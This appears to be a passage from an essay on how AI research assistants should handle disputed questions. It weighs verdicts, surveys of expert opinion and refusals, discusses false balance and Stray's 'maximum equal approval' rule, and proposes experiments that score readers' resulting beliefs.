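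Research agents often cover only one side of a disputed question. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the agents they highlight gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of debate questions. They counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either a point in favour or a point against.

None of these tests would reliably catch the opposite fault, false balance. An assistant that gave the pay-rise rumour and the salary records equal space could score well on all of them. Equal space does little harm in a pair of persuasive essays, but a fact source also needs a test of whether the weight it gives each side matches the evidence.

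### Verdicts, surveys of opinion and refusals

A patient who asks whether a treatment works wants to know what the evidence shows. If nine good trials find that it works and one weak trial finds that it doesn't, "experts disagree" is true but misleading. Listing opinions without weighing them also leaves that task to the patient, who is least equipped to do it. Later evidence can also count against a verdict such as "80% likely", so people can keep a record of such verdicts and see whether the system's confidence is justified.

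But a wrong verdict from a widely used assistant may give millions of people the same error at once. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, warn that agreement among scientists or fact-checkers can reflect shared bias, and they want researchers to distinguish false claims from misleading ones and from those the researchers merely dislike. A machine should follow the same advice. They go too far in arguing that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim. Someone who has never looked up congressional salaries could easily believe the pay-rise rumour, although the records plainly contradict it.

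The case for reporting the spread of views is strongest when informed people have examined the same evidence and still differ. Such a report is a factual claim, which a survey of economists, for example, could confirm or refute. For controversial topics, Stray proposes a rule called "maximum equal approval". People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective, and the machine should look for the answer with the highest approval rate that is the same on both sides. If 90% of the left and 40% of the right approve of one draft, 60% of each side approve of a second, and 45% of each side approve of a third, the rule picks the second.

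People can approve of an answer in this sense while disagreeing with its conclusion, so the rule doesn't force a machine to flatter anyone. However, somebody must decide which topics are controversial and who the sides are. If one side will approve only when the answer treats a false rumour as a live possibility, the rule rewards false balance. (Community Notes, which also depends on approval across camps, tends to stay silent in such cases.)

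Declining to answer makes most sense when no evidence could show an answer to be right, as with how much weight a person should give to a lost job. By declining, the machine avoids pushing millions of people towards one company's values. But if it refused to discuss the minimum wage at all, it would withhold the employment figures and both estimates, and the user might turn to a worse source. Refusals can also be biased, if the machine turns down requests from one side more often than from the other. So it is better to give the facts and the main reasons on each side, and decline only to make the final value judgement.

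### Disputes that come to an end

As with source rankings, a good test would use questions that will be settled later, such as forecasts with a fixed date and causal claims that a large trial is about to test. Researchers could randomly show each reader one of three responses: a verdict with a probability, a summary of expert views, or a refusal. They would then ask for the reader's own probability and wait for the result.

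Squared error would score all three groups on the same scale. A reader who gives a claim a 70% chance of being true scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false, so lower is better. If readers who saw a verdict ended up no closer to the truth than readers who saw a refusal, the verdict was useless, even if it cited its sources perfectly. Because the score measures what readers came to believe, it would also expose answers that mislead with true facts. Researchers should report the results by political side, because a verdict could help one side while the other ignores it.

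A different experiment would test Uscinski's explanation that fact-checkers agree because they share a political bias. Left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers would separately rate the same claims, each already split into measured, causal and evaluative parts. If the two groups still agreed on the causal parts, shared bias could hardly be the reason. If they agreed only on the measured parts, a machine trained on fact-checkers' verdicts should present causal claims as estimates, attributed to whoever made them.

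No later result can show whether a value judgement was right. Researchers could still check whether the facts in an answer are right and whether people on each side think it represents their views fairly, but a machine could pass both tests without showing whether a minimum-wage rise was a mistake.
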